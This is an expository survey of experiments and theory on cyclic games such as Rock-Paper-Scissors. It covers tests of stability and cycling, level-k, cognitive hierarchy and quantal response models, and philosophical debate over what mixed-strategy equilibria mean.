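An experiment can distinguish the two predictions if it uses a game in which they differ widely. Cason, Friedman and Hopkins (2010), in *Testing the TASP*, added a fourth action, "Dumb", which is never the best response to any single action. In equilibrium, players choose it half the time, but in the unstable version of the game, the TASP predicts that they never choose it. Players did choose it less often in the unstable game than in the stable one, as the TASP predicts, but only when the stakes were high, and they still chose it much more often than predicted.

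### Are groups further from an unstable equilibrium?

Hoffman and colleagues (2015) tested the stability condition with 360 students in 30 sessions of 12. In each of 100 rounds, each student's choice was matched against the choices of all 11 others in the session. A loss was worth 0, a tie 1 and a win 1.1, 2 or 4, depending on the version. Relative to a tie, a loss is therefore worse by *b* = 1 and a win is better by *a* = 0.1, 1 or 3. This makes the equilibrium unstable when a win is worth 1.1, borderline when it is worth 2 and stable when it is worth 4. In all three versions, the equilibrium mix is to play each action one third of the time.

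To measure how far each group was from equal shares, the researchers counted the players who would have to change their choice to leave four on each action. If everyone chose at random, this number would average about 1.9 over a session, and 95% of sessions would have averages between 1.70 and 2.11. With wins of 1.1, nine of the ten sessions had averages above this range. With wins of 2 or 4, 19 of the 20 sessions had averages inside it and one had an average below it.

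The unstable groups were not just slow to find the equilibrium. The difference remained in the last 50 rounds alone, and also after excluding all rounds before a group first had exactly four players on each action.

A group can be far from equilibrium without cycling. When a win pays hardly more than a tie, players lose little by crowding onto one action and staying there, as one group in Wang, Xu and Zhou's experiment did with Rock. But some of Hoffman and colleagues' data do suggest cycles. In half the sessions, players saw only their own payoff and the group's average. They were 14 percentage points more likely to repeat a choice if it had earned more than the average than if it had earned less. In these sessions, rounds with many Scissors players tended to come before rounds with many Rock players, and so on around the cycle, in all three versions.

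### Cycles in continuous time

Cason and colleagues (2014) set out to observe the cycles directly. Two of their three games are the ones that served earlier to test the equilibrium formula. The third has the same equilibrium mix, (1/4, 1/4, 1/2), and the same equilibrium payoff. Each cell below gives the payoffs of one action against the first, second and third actions:

| Own action | Unstable game | Stable game | Reversed unstable game |
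|---|---|---|---|
| First (Rock) | 60, 0, 66 | 36, 24, 66 | 60, 72, 30 |
| Second (Paper) | 72, 60, 30 | 96, 36, 30 | 0, 60, 66 |
| Third (Scissors) | 0, 72, 60 | 24, 96, 36 | 72, 0, 60 |

In the unstable game, the wins, measured relative to a tie, have a product of 864, and the losses have a product of 108,000. In the stable game, the product is 108,000 for the wins and 864 for the losses. The reversed game has the same sizes of win and loss as the unstable game, but the best responses run in the opposite direction, from the first action to the third to the second. Players saw only the labels A, B and C.

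The researchers ran 11 sessions with eight students each. Every student played against the average choice of the group, for 25 paid periods of three minutes. A coloured triangle on the screen showed how much every possible mix would currently earn, so nobody had to calculate a best response. Students chose in one of four ways:

- Continuous, instant: they could change their mix at any time, with immediate effect.
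- Continuous, slow: their mix moved gradually towards the one they clicked on, taking ten seconds to go from one pure action to another.
- Discrete, mixed: everyone chose a mix at the same time, once every nine seconds.
- Discrete, pure: the same, but with single actions only.

The average choices were close to equilibrium, although statistical tests rejected an exact match in all nine combinations:

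| Game and way of choosing | First action | Second action | Third action | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Equilibrium* | 25% | 25% | 50% | 48 |
| Stable, continuous instant | 22.6% | 26.9% | 50.4% | 47.6 |
| Stable, continuous slow | 23.6% | 26.5% | 50.0% | 48.0 |
| Stable, discrete mixed | 24.2% | 29.4% | 46.4% | 48.0 |
| Stable, discrete pure | 24.7% | 32.0% | 43.3% | 47.6 |
| *TASP, unstable game* | 24.2% | 31.0% | 44.9% | 51.1 |
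| Unstable, continuous instant | 24.7% | 31.8% | 43.5% | 49.8 |
| Unstable, continuous slow | 22.8% | 28.1% | 49.1% | 49.1 |
| Unstable, discrete mixed | 22.5% | 34.2% | 43.3% | 49.7 |
| Unstable, discrete pure | 20.5% | 33.7% | 45.8% | 50.7 |
| *TASP, reversed game* | 31.0% | 24.2% | 44.9% | 51.1 |
| Reversed, continuous slow | 30.3% | 24.0% | 45.7% | 48.8 |

In the unstable games, the averages differed from equilibrium in the direction of the TASP, and the tests rejected the TASP in only two of the five cases. Players chose Paper more often than Rock in the unstable game, as the TASP predicts, but they also did so in the stable game, where theory predicts no difference, which weakens this support. However, the gap was about twice as large in the unstable game, and players chose Rock more often than Paper in the reversed game.

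The payoffs are stronger evidence. Players earned more than 48 in all the unstable conditions, and always more than in the corresponding stable condition. In the unstable games, a tie pays each player 60, which is more than the average of a win and a loss for any pair of actions. When a group strays far from the equilibrium, ties become more common, so the players earn more. In the stable game, a tie pays less than the average of a win and a loss, and straying from the equilibrium tends to reduce players' earnings.

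### The direction and size of the cycles

To count cycles, Cason and colleagues drew a line from the equilibrium to the edge of the triangle of possible shares, and recorded each time the group's average crossed it. Their rotation index is 1 if every crossing is in the direction from Rock to Paper to Scissors, −1 if every crossing is in the other direction, and 0 if the two balance. Wang, Zhu and Xu (2013), in *A Comment on "Cycles and Instability in a Rock-Paper-Scissors Population Game"*, found two errors in the counting program, which Cason and colleagues confirmed. The table uses the corrected values. It also gives the root-mean-square distance between the group's shares and the equilibrium mix:

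| Game and way of choosing | Rotation index | Typical distance |
|---|---|---|
| Stable, continuous slow | 0.87 | 0.12 |
| Stable, continuous instant | 0.65 | 0.20 |
| Stable, discrete mixed | 0.38 | 0.22 |
| Stable, discrete pure | 0.13 | 0.30 |
| Unstable, continuous slow | 1.00 | 0.21 |
| Unstable, continuous instant | 0.94 | 0.33 |
| Unstable, discrete mixed | 0.79 | 0.30 |
| Unstable, discrete pure | 0.79 | 0.36 |
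| Reversed, continuous slow | −0.93 | 0.22 |

In the unstable game with slow adjustment, groups completed about eight cycles in three minutes and almost never crossed the line backwards. In the reversed game, they cycled about as often in the opposite direction. This is strong evidence that best responses drove the cycles, because a general habit of moving from A to B to C would have produced cycles in the same direction in both games.

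The cycles were larger in the unstable game than in the stable one under both ways of choosing actions. They were still smaller than the Shapley triangle, whose typical distance from equilibrium is 0.43. Chance explains part of the distance when players can choose only single actions. If eight players each drew independently from the equilibrium mix, their combined choices would typically be 0.28 away from it, so the 0.30 for groups in the stable game is hardly more than chance would produce.

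### Why did the stable game keep cycling?

Under the best-response dynamics, cycles in the stable game should die out. In continuous time, they usually shrank from the first period of a block to the last but did not disappear. Even in the later periods, groups were typically about 0.1 away from the equilibrium.

Cason and colleagues attribute the cycles to people choosing best responses imprecisely and adjusting in steps instead of smoothly. In their model, players move part of the way towards a mix in which better actions are more likely but the best one is not certain. The step size is the fraction of players who adjust, multiplied by how far each of them moves.

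Imprecision alone would not keep play cycling in the stable game. If adjustment were perfectly smooth, the group would still settle, though at a point slightly different from the equilibrium mix. In the unstable game, imprecision makes the cycles smaller than the Shapley triangle, and enough of it would stop them.

Large steps cause overshooting. In the extreme case, the coffee sellers all go to yesterday's best pitch, so they arrive at the same place and all move on together the next day. With less extreme steps, a group can pass the equilibrium, turn back too late and pass it again. At one level of imprecision in Cason and colleagues' model, play in the stable game settles if the step size is below about 0.3 and keeps moving if it is larger. The unstable game has larger cycles than the stable game at every step size they simulated.

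The observed distances fit this account well. Steps should be smallest with slow continuous adjustment and get larger with instant adjustment, discrete mixed choices and discrete pure choices, in that order. The stable groups' distances from equilibrium follow this order, and the unstable groups' distances do so with one exception. But the researchers developed this part of the theory after collecting the data, so they did not predict the pattern in advance. As calculated above, chance could also account for most of the distance in the stable game with pure choices.

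### Do cycles need continuous time?

In the stable game with discrete choices, the rotation index was not reliably different from zero. Wang, Zhu and Xu argue that play did cycle, but around a different point. When they moved the end of the counting line from the equilibrium to a point nearer the players' average choices, the index became significant, at 0.41 for mixed choices and 0.14 for pure ones. But they found these points by searching the triangle, and testing many centres is likely to produce some significant results by chance.

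Cason and colleagues asked whether cycles fade when players have to choose simultaneously. Xu, Zhou and Wang (2013) studied this question in ordinary Rock-Paper-Scissors in *Cycle frequency in standard Rock-Paper-Scissors games*, with twelve groups and the same set-up as Wang, Xu and Zhou's experiment. On average, the groups completed 0.029 cycles per round from Rock to Paper to Scissors, or about eight and a half cycles in 300 rounds. Nine of the twelve had a net rotation in that direction, and the cycles did not fade in the later rounds.

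At this speed, Cason and colleagues could easily have missed a cycle, because each of their discrete periods had only 20 rounds, enough for little more than half a cycle. Even with twelve groups, Xu and colleagues needed about 150 rounds before the cycling was statistically clear.

They show that a model of imprecise best responses can reproduce the average speed when they fit one parameter to it. But the model's players respond to the whole group's choices in the last round, whereas the students saw only their own opponent's choice. The students therefore can't have followed the model's rule exactly, and the habits of repeating and switching described in the previous section explain these slow cycles more simply. The best-response explanation is much more convincing for Cason and colleagues' players, who could see the current best response on their screens.

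## Which models of limited reasoning fit the departures?

In a Nash equilibrium, players have correct beliefs about each other and choose best responses to those beliefs. Each of the two main models of limited reasoning drops one of these assumptions. In a level-k model, players choose best responses but expect others to reason fewer steps than they do. In a quantal response equilibrium, players have correct beliefs but make mistakes, and they make a mistake less often the more it lowers their expected payoff.

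### Level-k and the cognitive hierarchy

A level-k model starts with a level-0 player, who follows a simple rule such as choosing every action equally often. A level-1 player chooses the best response to level 0, a level-2 player the best response to level 1, and so on. In the uneven example, this gives:

| Level | Expects the other seller to choose | Chooses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (no expectation) | each pitch a third of the time |
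| 1 | each pitch a third of the time | B |
| 2 | B | C |
| 3 | C | A |
| 4 | A | B |

Level 4 makes the same choice as level 1, and the cycle repeats from there. Thinking further ahead therefore doesn't bring a player closer to equilibrium. A player in a cyclic game does best by being exactly one step ahead of the other player. Thinking further ahead does lead towards equilibrium in some other games, such as one in which the player who guesses closest to two thirds of the average guess wins. Each extra step in that game lowers the guess towards the equilibrium of zero.

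Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004), in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games*, proposed a variant in which players expect to meet a mixture of all the lower levels, in their true relative proportions. The share of players at level *k* follows a Poisson distribution,

f(*k*) = e^(−τ) τ^*k* / *k*!,

where τ is the average level. Camerer and colleagues fitted the model to nearly 100 games and suggested 1.5 as a value of τ that should work for many others.

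With τ = 1.5, 22% of players are at level 0, 33% at level 1, 25% at level 2 and 13% at level 3. In the uneven example, level 1 again chooses B. Level 2 expects to find the other seller at B 73% of the time, and chooses C. Level 3 expects to find the other seller at A 9% of the time, at B 51% and at C 40%, and chooses A. The few players at higher levels choose B or C. Overall, 20.0% of players choose A, 47.0% choose B and 33.0% choose C, compared with 20.0%, 46.7% and 33.3% in the equilibrium mix.

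The totals from an experiment with the uneven example therefore wouldn't be enough to distinguish equilibrium from a cognitive hierarchy in which nobody above level 0 randomises. Individual choices might be, because most people in the hierarchy would choose the same pitch every time if they met a new partner each round and never learned the results.

### Quantal response

In the usual version of quantal response, the logit, a player chooses action *i* with probability

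xᵢ = e^(λπᵢ) / (e^(λπ_A) + e^(λπ_B) + e^(λπ_C)),

where πᵢ is the action's expected payoff and λ is the player's precision. At λ = 0 the player chooses at random, and as λ grows the choice approaches a best response. In a quantal response equilibrium, the expected payoffs come from the other player's actual probabilities, which satisfy the same formula.

At precision 1, the solution for the uneven example is about (0.28, 0.42, 0.30). Against that mix, A earns 1.03, B 1.42 and C 1.11. Raising e to these powers gives 2.79, 4.15 and 3.04, and dividing each by their sum gives the same probabilities. At precision 5, the mix is (0.23, 0.46, 0.31), already close to the Nash equilibrium.

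The models are easier to tell apart if B's payoff against A rises further, from 4 to 9:

| B's payoff against A | Model | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Nash equilibrium | 20% | 47% | 33% |
| 4 | Cognitive hierarchy, τ = 1.5 | 20% | 47% | 33% |
| 4 | Quantal response, λ = 1 | 28% | 42% | 30% |
| 9 | Nash equilibrium | 10% | 57% | 33% |
| 9 | Cognitive hierarchy, τ = 1.5 | 20% | 47% | 33% |
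| 9 | Quantal response, λ = 1 | 20% | 55% | 25% |

The larger prize hardly changes the cognitive hierarchy model's predictions, because levels 1 to 3 choose the same pitches as before. So the model's close match with equilibrium in the uneven example is a coincidence of the payoffs.

Quantal response equilibrium also predicts that more popular actions earn more, whereas in a Nash equilibrium all the actions in use earn the same. Zhang and colleagues' players, who had not seen the payoffs, did not fit this pattern. They chose Rock least often, although it earned the most against the observed choices. Because the three actions' shares were nearly equal, the model can still fit if precision is close to zero, but it then predicts little more than random choice.

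An estimate of precision is meaningful only with its units. Wright and Leyton-Brown (2013) point out in *Predicting Human Behavior in Unrepeated, Simultaneous-Move Games* that adding a constant to all the payoffs leaves the quantal response equilibrium unchanged, but multiplying them by a constant changes it. A precision of 1 in the cart game becomes 0.01 if we write the payoffs as 100 and 200 instead of 1 and 2.

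The two approaches are related. In *Heterogeneous quantal response equilibrium and cognitive hierarchies*, Rogers, Palfrey and Camerer present a model in which precision varies between players and players can underestimate how precise others are. The cognitive hierarchy is a special case of this model.

### The even example needs a bias or a history

Neither model predicts any departure from equal shares in the even example. If Paul chooses each pitch a third of the time, all of Ines's pitches earn 1, so the logit formula gives each a probability of one third at every precision. No other mix used by both players satisfies the formula. If both players chose A more than a third of the time, B would earn more than A, so they would have to choose B even more often. By the same argument, they would have to choose C more often than B, and A more often than C, which is impossible.

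The level-k model fits the departures no better. A level-1 player facing a uniform level 0 is indifferent among the three actions, and the usual assumption is that indifferent players choose uniformly. Every higher level then also faces uniform play, so the model predicts uniform choice at every level.

A small bias at level 0 changes this. Suppose level-0 sellers go to A 40% of the time and to B and C 30% each. Then A earns 0.9, B 1.1 and C 1.0, so every level-1 seller goes to B. A seller with precision 1 and the same beliefs goes to B only 37% of the time. The level-k model doesn't explain where the bias comes from. A modeller would have to assume, for example, the slight preference for Rock among Wang and colleagues' players.

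Adding a bias doesn't explain every departure. Two people who choose independently among three actions with the same probabilities will match at least a third of the time, but partners in Friedman and colleagues' cart game matched much less often. A model of a single decision can't produce that result, or the way players' choices depend on whether they won or lost, unless it includes what players learn from earlier rounds.

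### Rock-Paper-Scissors with the opponent's record on display

Before each best-of-three match, the Facebook game Roshambull showed players how often their opponent had played Rock, Paper and Scissors, both in opening throws and overall, along with the opponent's last five matches. It did not show players their own record. Batzilis, Jaffe and colleagues (2019), in *Behavior in Strategic Settings*, analysed the first choice in each of the 2.6 million matches from the game's first twelve weeks in 2007. Much of their analysis concerns 7,758 players with at least 100 matches each.

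In equilibrium, seeing an opponent's record makes no difference, because each player expects the opponent to choose each action a third of the time regardless of the record. The first choices of 82% of experienced players were statistically indistinguishable from equal shares. But 47% of experienced players reacted detectably to their opponents' records, compared with about 5% expected by chance. Among players who had already played 100 matches, an 18-percentage-point increase in the opponent's past share of Scissors raised the probability of Rock by 9 points.

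Batzilis and colleagues adapted level-k to this setting. A level-0 choice ignores both records. A level-1 choice is the best response to the opponent's record of first choices, as in fictitious play. A level-2 choice is the best response to an opponent who is doing the same with the player's own record. The researchers estimated how often each experienced player used each level:

| Version of the model | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 |
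|---|---|---|---|
| Standard level-k | 73.8% | 18.5% | 7.7% |
| Cognitive hierarchy | 75.0% | 16.1% | 9.0% |
| Level-k, ignoring losses | 72.2% | 21.1% | 6.7% |

These are average shares of choices, not shares of people. Most players mixed levels, and almost nobody used level 1 all the time. The three quarters of choices assigned to level 0 weren't necessarily thoughtless, because perfect equilibrium play also ignores the records. Level 0 also includes any strategy the researchers left out, such as looking for patterns in the last five matches.

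In the version that ignores losses, players try to beat the opponent's most common past choice. If the opponent has played 40% Rock, 25% Paper and 35% Scissors, these players would choose Paper, which wins 40% of the time but loses 35%. Rock is the best response because it wins 35% of the time and loses only 25%. The version that ignores losses fitted best for half the players, and for 85% of those whose choices clearly favoured one of the three versions.

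The regression estimates also suggest that people think more about winning than about losing. If players gave wins and losses equal weight, an opponent's past Scissors would draw them to Rock as strongly as past Paper would put them off it. Among people who never reached 100 matches, the effect of Scissors was about six times as large as that of Paper. Among those who did, the ratio was about 3.5 in their first hundred matches and 2.6 afterwards, so people seem to learn to take losses into account.

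### Level 1 or quantal response?

A level-1 player always takes the action with the highest expected payoff, even if its advantage is tiny. Under quantal response, a larger advantage makes the action more likely. Batzilis and colleagues compared the two models for each player. Their version of quantal response bases a player's beliefs on the opponent's record, so the comparison does not test quantal response equilibrium, which requires beliefs to be correct.

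Level 1 fitted clearly better for 17.9% of players and quantal response for 17.7%. For the rest, neither model fitted clearly better. In versions of the models that did not account for losses, the shares were 26.4% for level 1 and 12.3% for quantal response.

Yet players in general were more likely to make the level-1 choice when its expected payoff advantage was larger, particularly if the opponent had a long record. For less experienced players, the same increase in expected payoff raised the probability of that choice by 1.6 percentage points if the opponent had played fewer than 14 games, and by 14 points if the opponent had played more than 46. Responding more to a longer record is sensible, because a lopsided record of ten games may well be luck, but a strict level-1 player would ignore the record's length.

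Reacting to records made players predictable. To find out how much an opponent could gain, the researchers estimated players' reactions from half the data and used them to forecast choices in the other half. Someone who always played the best response to the forecast would have won 41.7% of first choices and lost 27.4%, a profit of 14.3 cents for every dollar staked. The experienced players would have made 1.49 cents. (The game was for prestige points, so the dollars are hypothetical.)

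Playing level 1 every time would have earned about 2.5 cents, and playing level 2 every time about 14.9 cents. Level 2 was the most profitable of the simple strategies but also the rarest, probably because a level-2 player needs to know their own record, which the app did not display. Its low share may therefore reflect memory and screen design more than how many steps ahead people can think.

### Do better mind-readers win more?

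If depth of reasoning matters, people with better theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe, should have an advantage. Nguyen, Flagg and Gonzalez (2025), in *Exploring the Role of Theory of Mind in Human Decision Making*, gave 433 online participants questionnaires on theory of mind and had each play 20 rounds of Rock-Paper-Scissors. A win earned 2 points, a tie 1 and a loss 0, but everyone received a flat four dollars. In three studies, 87 people played a program with a fixed rule, 96 played a program whose rule was partly random, and 250 played each other.

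The questionnaires produced seven scores, including one for following stories of the form "Ann thinks that Bob believes that Carol knows". Participants who scored higher on it tended to earn more points against the fixed program. This was the only clear result for any single score among 42 estimates (seven scores, three kinds of opponent and two measures of success), and chance alone would produce about two such results.

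When Nguyen and colleagues combined the scores into two factors, they found the reverse. Neither factor was associated with results against the fixed program, but against the partly random program and human opponents, one was associated with better results and the other with worse. The factors contained different scores in each study, so it is hard to say what either measures.

The design could hardly have detected a modest effect, because over 20 rounds luck alone typically moves a player's share of the available points by about nine percentage points. The measure of "prediction accuracy" does not help, because it is the fraction of rounds won, and nobody asked players what they expected. People scored higher against the fixed program than against each other, but this comparison is less informative than it looks, because two people who share 2 points every round must average exactly half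 the points.

A high score on such a questionnaire is not an estimate of someone's level in a level-k model, and a high level would not guarantee success in a cyclic game. If all players make the same assumption about how level-0 players act, a level-3 player in Rock-Paper-Scissors beats a level-2 player but loses to a level-1 player.

### Do the models predict new data?

A model with adjustable parameters can fit existing data well and still predict new data badly. Camerer and colleagues fitted the cognitive hierarchy model to 22 games with mixed equilibria, and it described the choices better than Nash equilibrium did. The estimated average level of reasoning was 1.48 when they used one value for all 22 games. When they estimated it separately for each game, it ranged from 0.86 to 9.07, although they report that this improved the fit only a little.

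Wright and Leyton-Brown ran a stricter test on 142 two-player games from ten earlier studies. They repeatedly estimated each model's parameters on nine tenths of the games and predicted people's choices in the rest. How well a model fit the first set was a poor guide to how well it predicted the second. Its rank was the same in both only 45% of the time, and one model came fifth in fitting and fourteenth in prediction.

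Even so, most of the models predicted play better than a version of Nash equilibrium that allows for random errors, and the best ones combined limited steps of reasoning with quantal response. The basic cognitive hierarchy fit best with an average level between 0.70 and 0.76, much lower than Camerer and colleagues had recommended. With an average of 0.73, it would predict 16% at A, 51% at B and 33% at C in the uneven example.

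Only 21 of the 142 games had a unique equilibrium in mixed strategies. In a separate analysis of those games, level-k and the cognitive hierarchy predicted better than quantal response equilibrium, and the combined model no longer had its usual advantage. This is the most relevant evidence for cyclic games, but it is limited. It comes from 1,387 choices by people who had no chance to learn, and the games do not necessarily have a three-step cycle.

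Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2024), in *Capturing the Complexity of Human Strategic Decision-Making with Machine Learning*, collected a much larger data set of over 93,000 choices in 2,416 games. It doesn't fill the gap, because every game had only two actions per player and they left out games without a fixed equilibrium. They scored each model on a scale from 0% for random guessing to 100% for a neural network trained on the choices. Nash equilibrium scored 24%, and a level-1 model with quantal response and risk aversion scored 82%. Letting the number of reasoning steps and the amount of noise depend on the game raised the score to 97%. People made more mistakes in more complicated games, so a precision estimated in one game may not suit another.

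In repeated play, the models' main weakness is the kind of history they use. A level-1 player who looks only at an opponent's overall frequencies can't exploit a program that nearly always shifts from Rock to Paper to Scissors, because the program plays all three equally often. Yet the people in Brockbank's experiment beat such programs, and so did the agent built by Cross and colleagues. Without the part that proposes and tests rules, the agent's win rate against the four simplest programs was only 14% to 50%. Even the full agent is an imperfect model of people, because its main version usually lost to a program that copied the player's last action, and people found that program easy to beat.

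## Does rationality alone lead players to the equilibrium mix?

Level-k models and quantal response explain departures from equilibrium by limits on reasoning, but people without those limits wouldn't necessarily choose the equilibrium mix either. Suppose Ines and Paul both know the payoffs of the uneven example, always choose a best response to their beliefs, and can follow any argument, however long. They meet only once, so neither has a record of the other's choices.

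If Paul goes to A, B and C with probabilities 1/5, 7/15 and 1/3, every pitch earns Ines 17/15. She would do equally well by going to A, by tossing a coin between B and C, or by using the equilibrium mix. Milchtaich (2020), in *Best-Response Equilibrium*, points out that the probabilities of the actions a player uses are unimportant to that player. Ines's probabilities matter to Paul, because he would go to B if he knew she was going to A. But unless he can predict her choice, she loses nothing by ignoring the equilibrium mix.

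Grüne-Yanoff and Lehtinen, in *Philosophy of Game Theory*, add that randomising may take time or attention, in which case an otherwise indifferent player would prefer a fixed choice. Even a slight burden of this kind would leave the cart game with no equilibrium, because each seller would always prefer some fixed pitch to any mix, and no pair of fixed pitches is an equilibrium.

### What could the probabilities mean?

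Whether the indifference is a problem depends on what the probabilities describe. To the two interpretations that Osborne gives, deliberate randomising and shares of a population, game theorists have added two others:

| Interpretation | What a probability of 7/15 for B means |
|---|---|
| Deliberate randomising | Ines draws one of 15 slips of paper, seven of which are marked B |
| Shares of a population | Seven out of every 15 sellers always go to B |
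| Small private payoff differences | For about seven in 15 of the sellers Paul might meet, B is the best choice |
| The other player's beliefs | Paul thinks there is a 7/15 chance that Ines will go to B |

The oldest interpretation of a mixed strategy is that players randomise deliberately. This explains why someone would mix if an opponent might find out their plans, because a player who has not yet drawn a slip can't give the choice away. It doesn't explain why a player who is safe from discovery would randomise. Bluffing in poker and serving in tennis are the usual examples, but Grüne-Yanoff and Lehtinen, following Rubinstein, note that these players are not indifferent. Someone who always bluffs soon becomes predictable, so varying is strictly better than always bluffing. That reason depends on repetition, so it doesn't apply to Ines and Paul, who meet only once.

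Nash described the population interpretation in his 1950 doctoral thesis and called it "mass action". He assumed that people gather information about how well each action pays, but not that they know the whole game or can reason their way through it. The exact proportions matter under this interpretation because if more than a fifth of sellers went to A, for example, B would earn more than A, and some sellers at A would have a reason to move. But this account relies on experience rather than reasoning, and experience can also lead to cycles. Grüne-Yanoff and Lehtinen object that population shares can't justify mixed strategies in a game between two particular people.

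### Small private differences in payoffs

Harsanyi showed in 1973 how a mixed equilibrium can arise when no player randomises or is indifferent. In his explanation, known as purification, the payoff table leaves out small influences on each player's preferences that only that player knows about. One morning Ines may prefer B because it is in the shade, or C because a friend works nearby.

Suppose that in the even example, each seller has a private bonus at each pitch. The bonuses are independent, and each is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 0.01. Each seller knows their own bonuses but only the range of the other's. If Ines thinks Paul will be at each pitch with probability one third, then at each pitch she expects to earn 1 plus her bonus there. With bonuses of 0.002 at A, 0.009 at B and 0.004 at C, she goes to B because she expects to earn the most there.

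Exact ties have probability zero, so almost every possible seller (a "type" in game theory) has one best pitch. The three bonuses have the same distribution, so each pitch is best for a third of types. Paul can't see Ines's bonuses, so he should expect her at each pitch with probability one third, and she should expect the same of him. Both beliefs are correct, and each seller chooses the pitch they prefer.

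In the uneven example, B has to be the best choice for more types than A, so its average payoff must be slightly higher. The logit formula from the previous section covers one version of this. It gives the exact choice probabilities of sellers who never make mistakes but have private bonuses from a particular bell-shaped distribution, the extreme-value distribution. A higher precision corresponds to smaller bonuses:

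| Standard deviation of the bonuses | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.28 (precision 1) | 28.0% | 41.6% | 30.4% |
| 0.26 (precision 5) | 22.8% | 45.9% | 31.2% |
| 0.026 (precision 50) | 20.3% | 46.7% | 33.0% |
| *Equilibrium mix, no bonuses* | 20.0% | 46.7% | 33.3% |

As the bonuses shrink, the shares approach the equilibrium mix. Harsanyi proved that the same happens in almost every game, however the private differences are distributed.

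Purification gives each seller a reason to choose a particular pitch, but only if they already expect the other to play close to the equilibrium mix. If Ines expects Paul to favour A slightly, as the biased level-0 sellers do in the previous section, B earns her 0.1 more than the next-best pitch. Her bonuses are at most 0.01, so she goes to B whatever they are. Harsanyi's argument gives her no reason to hold one belief about Paul rather than the other.

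Aumann's interpretation treats the probabilities as beliefs. Ines and Paul each go to a definite pitch, and Ines's "mix" is only Paul's uncertainty about where she will be. Neither player has to randomize, so neither needs a motive to do so. But if all three pitches are equally good for Ines, knowing that she is rational gives Paul no reason to put the chance of B at 7/15 rather than some other number.

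### Can a theory of rational play settle the beliefs?

An argument from the early years of game theory offers a reason. Suppose a complete theory of rational play recommends one strategy to each player, and Ines and Paul both know the theory and expect each other to follow it. Ines can then work out Paul's strategy. If her recommended strategy were not a best response to his, she would have a reason to depart from it. The same goes for Paul. For players who know the theory to have no reason to depart from it, it must recommend strategies that are best responses to each other, which is the definition of a Nash equilibrium.

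In many games the argument stops there, because several equilibria pass the test and the players still need some way to choose between them. The cart games have only one equilibrium, so in the uneven example, players who follow the argument can derive the exact probabilities 1/5, 7/15 and 1/3 from the payoff table without any experience, convention or conversation.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern used a version of this argument for zero-sum games in 1944. They reasoned that if a convincing theory existed, each player would have to assume that the opponent knew their strategy, so the theory should recommend a strategy that is still good when the opponent knows it. Nash extended the idea to other games in his thesis. He required that a rational prediction be unique, that the players be able to deduce it, and that knowing it not lead anyone to act against it. Luce and Raiffa argued similarly in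 *Games and Decisions* (1957).

In 1982, the economist Leif Johansen set out the assumptions for games with a single equilibrium. Hu and Kaneko (2026), in *Epistemological Bases for Nash and Rationalizability Theories of Prediction/Decision-Making in Games*, restate and defend them:

- Players base their decisions only on both players' available actions and payoffs.
- Each player assumes that the other is rational in the same way.
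- If a decision is rational for one player, the other can predict it correctly.
- Each player's decision maximises their payoff against the predicted decision.

The conclusion depends mostly on the assumption about correct prediction. That assumption holds if rationality picks out one strategy for each player, but Johansen's list does not establish that it does. Bonanno (1991), in *The Logic of Rational Play in Games of Perfect Information*, calls it a basic tenet of the field that a rational solution, if one exists, must be a Nash equilibrium. The argument from a known theory supports this conditional, but not the claim that a rational solution exists.

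### Must rationality recommend one strategy?

Philosophers such as Mathias Risse object that rationality may rule out some choices and permit all the rest. If the correct theory allows Ines and Paul each to go to any pitch, Ines can't use it to work out where Paul will be, and the argument fails at its first step. Such a theory is also not self-defeating when both players know it, because whichever pitch Ines chooses is a best response to something the theory permits Paul to do.

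Even if a theory recommended the equilibrium mix, the players would have no positive reason to follow it. Grüne-Yanoff and Lehtinen discuss Risse's view that a self-enforcing agreement should give people some incentive to keep it. By that standard, an agreement to use the equilibrium mix is weak. Ines loses nothing by breaking it if Paul keeps it, and if she suspects that he will go to A instead, she does better to break it too.

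One reply is to imagine an adviser who must publish a single recommendation to both sellers. "Go wherever you like" would not help them, and any specific advice other than the equilibrium mix would give at least one of them a reason to do something else. *Strategic Equilibrium* (van Damme, 1994) defines equilibrium this way, as an outcome that no player has an incentive to abandon when it is recommended to them all. This is a good argument about what the adviser should recommend, but it doesn't help two sellers who receive no recommendation.

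Hu and Kaneko reply that a permissive theory rests on a mistaken view of prediction. They argue that a player who respects the other as an independent decision-maker must choose something that is best against *all* the decisions the other might rationally make. Under a permissive theory, a choice need only be best against *some* of them, so players can pick their predictions arbitrarily.

If the sellers in the cart game can choose only fixed pitches, the "some" standard permits every pitch, but the "all" standard permits none, because no pitch is best against two others and no pair of pitches is an equilibrium. If the sellers can also mix, the "all" standard permits only the equilibrium mix. Hu and Kaneko suggest that players with finite reasoning ability would need simple probabilities, such as fractions of whole numbers, and both examples meet this condition.

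The "all" standard is stricter than ordinary rationality, however. People who face several possibilities usually weigh them by how likely they are instead of looking for an action that is best in every case, because there often isn't one. It is reasonable to want a non-arbitrary prediction, but that doesn't show that one exists.

### What does common knowledge of rationality exclude?

In 1984, Bernheim and Pearce independently asked what follows if the only things players know are the game and each other's rationality, and both are common knowledge. This means that both players know these things, both know that they both know them, and so on without end. The actions consistent with this assumption can be found by elimination. The first step removes every action that is not a best response to any belief about what the other player will do. Each later step does the same, but allows only beliefs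 about the actions that remain. The actions left when no more can be removed are called rationalizable.

In the cart games, the procedure removes nothing. Each pitch is the best response to one of the others, so a chain of beliefs can justify any choice:

| Ines goes to | She expects Paul at | She thinks he expects her at | She thinks he thinks she expects him at |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | C | B | A |
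| B | A | C | B |
| C | B | A | C |

For example, Ines goes to B because she expects Paul at A. He would go to A if he expected her at C, and she would go to C if she expected him at B. The chain repeats these three choices forever, so it never reaches a belief that conflicts with either player's rationality. In a level-k model, by contrast, the chain ends with a level-0 player who need not be rational.

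If Ines and Paul both reason this way, each may go to B expecting the other to be at A, and both will earn nothing. Neither has made a logical error, but both have false beliefs, so common knowledge of rationality does not produce correct beliefs here. Bicchieri (1988), in *Strategic behavior and counterfactuals*, complains that game theorists assume objectively correct beliefs without explaining what would produce them.

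Every mixed strategy is also rationalizable. If Ines believes that Paul uses the equilibrium mix, every mix is a best response for her, including one in which she goes to A 95% of the time.

A cycle can have this effect even in a game with an equilibrium in fixed choices. In one of Hu and Kaneko's examples, each player has three actions. One pair of actions gives both players 5, the highest payoff in the game, and is the only equilibrium in fixed choices. Each player's other two actions form a game of Matching Pennies, in which best responses run in a cycle. Every action in the cycle is the best response to another action in it, so all three actions are rationalizable for both players.

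### What would Ines and Paul have to know?

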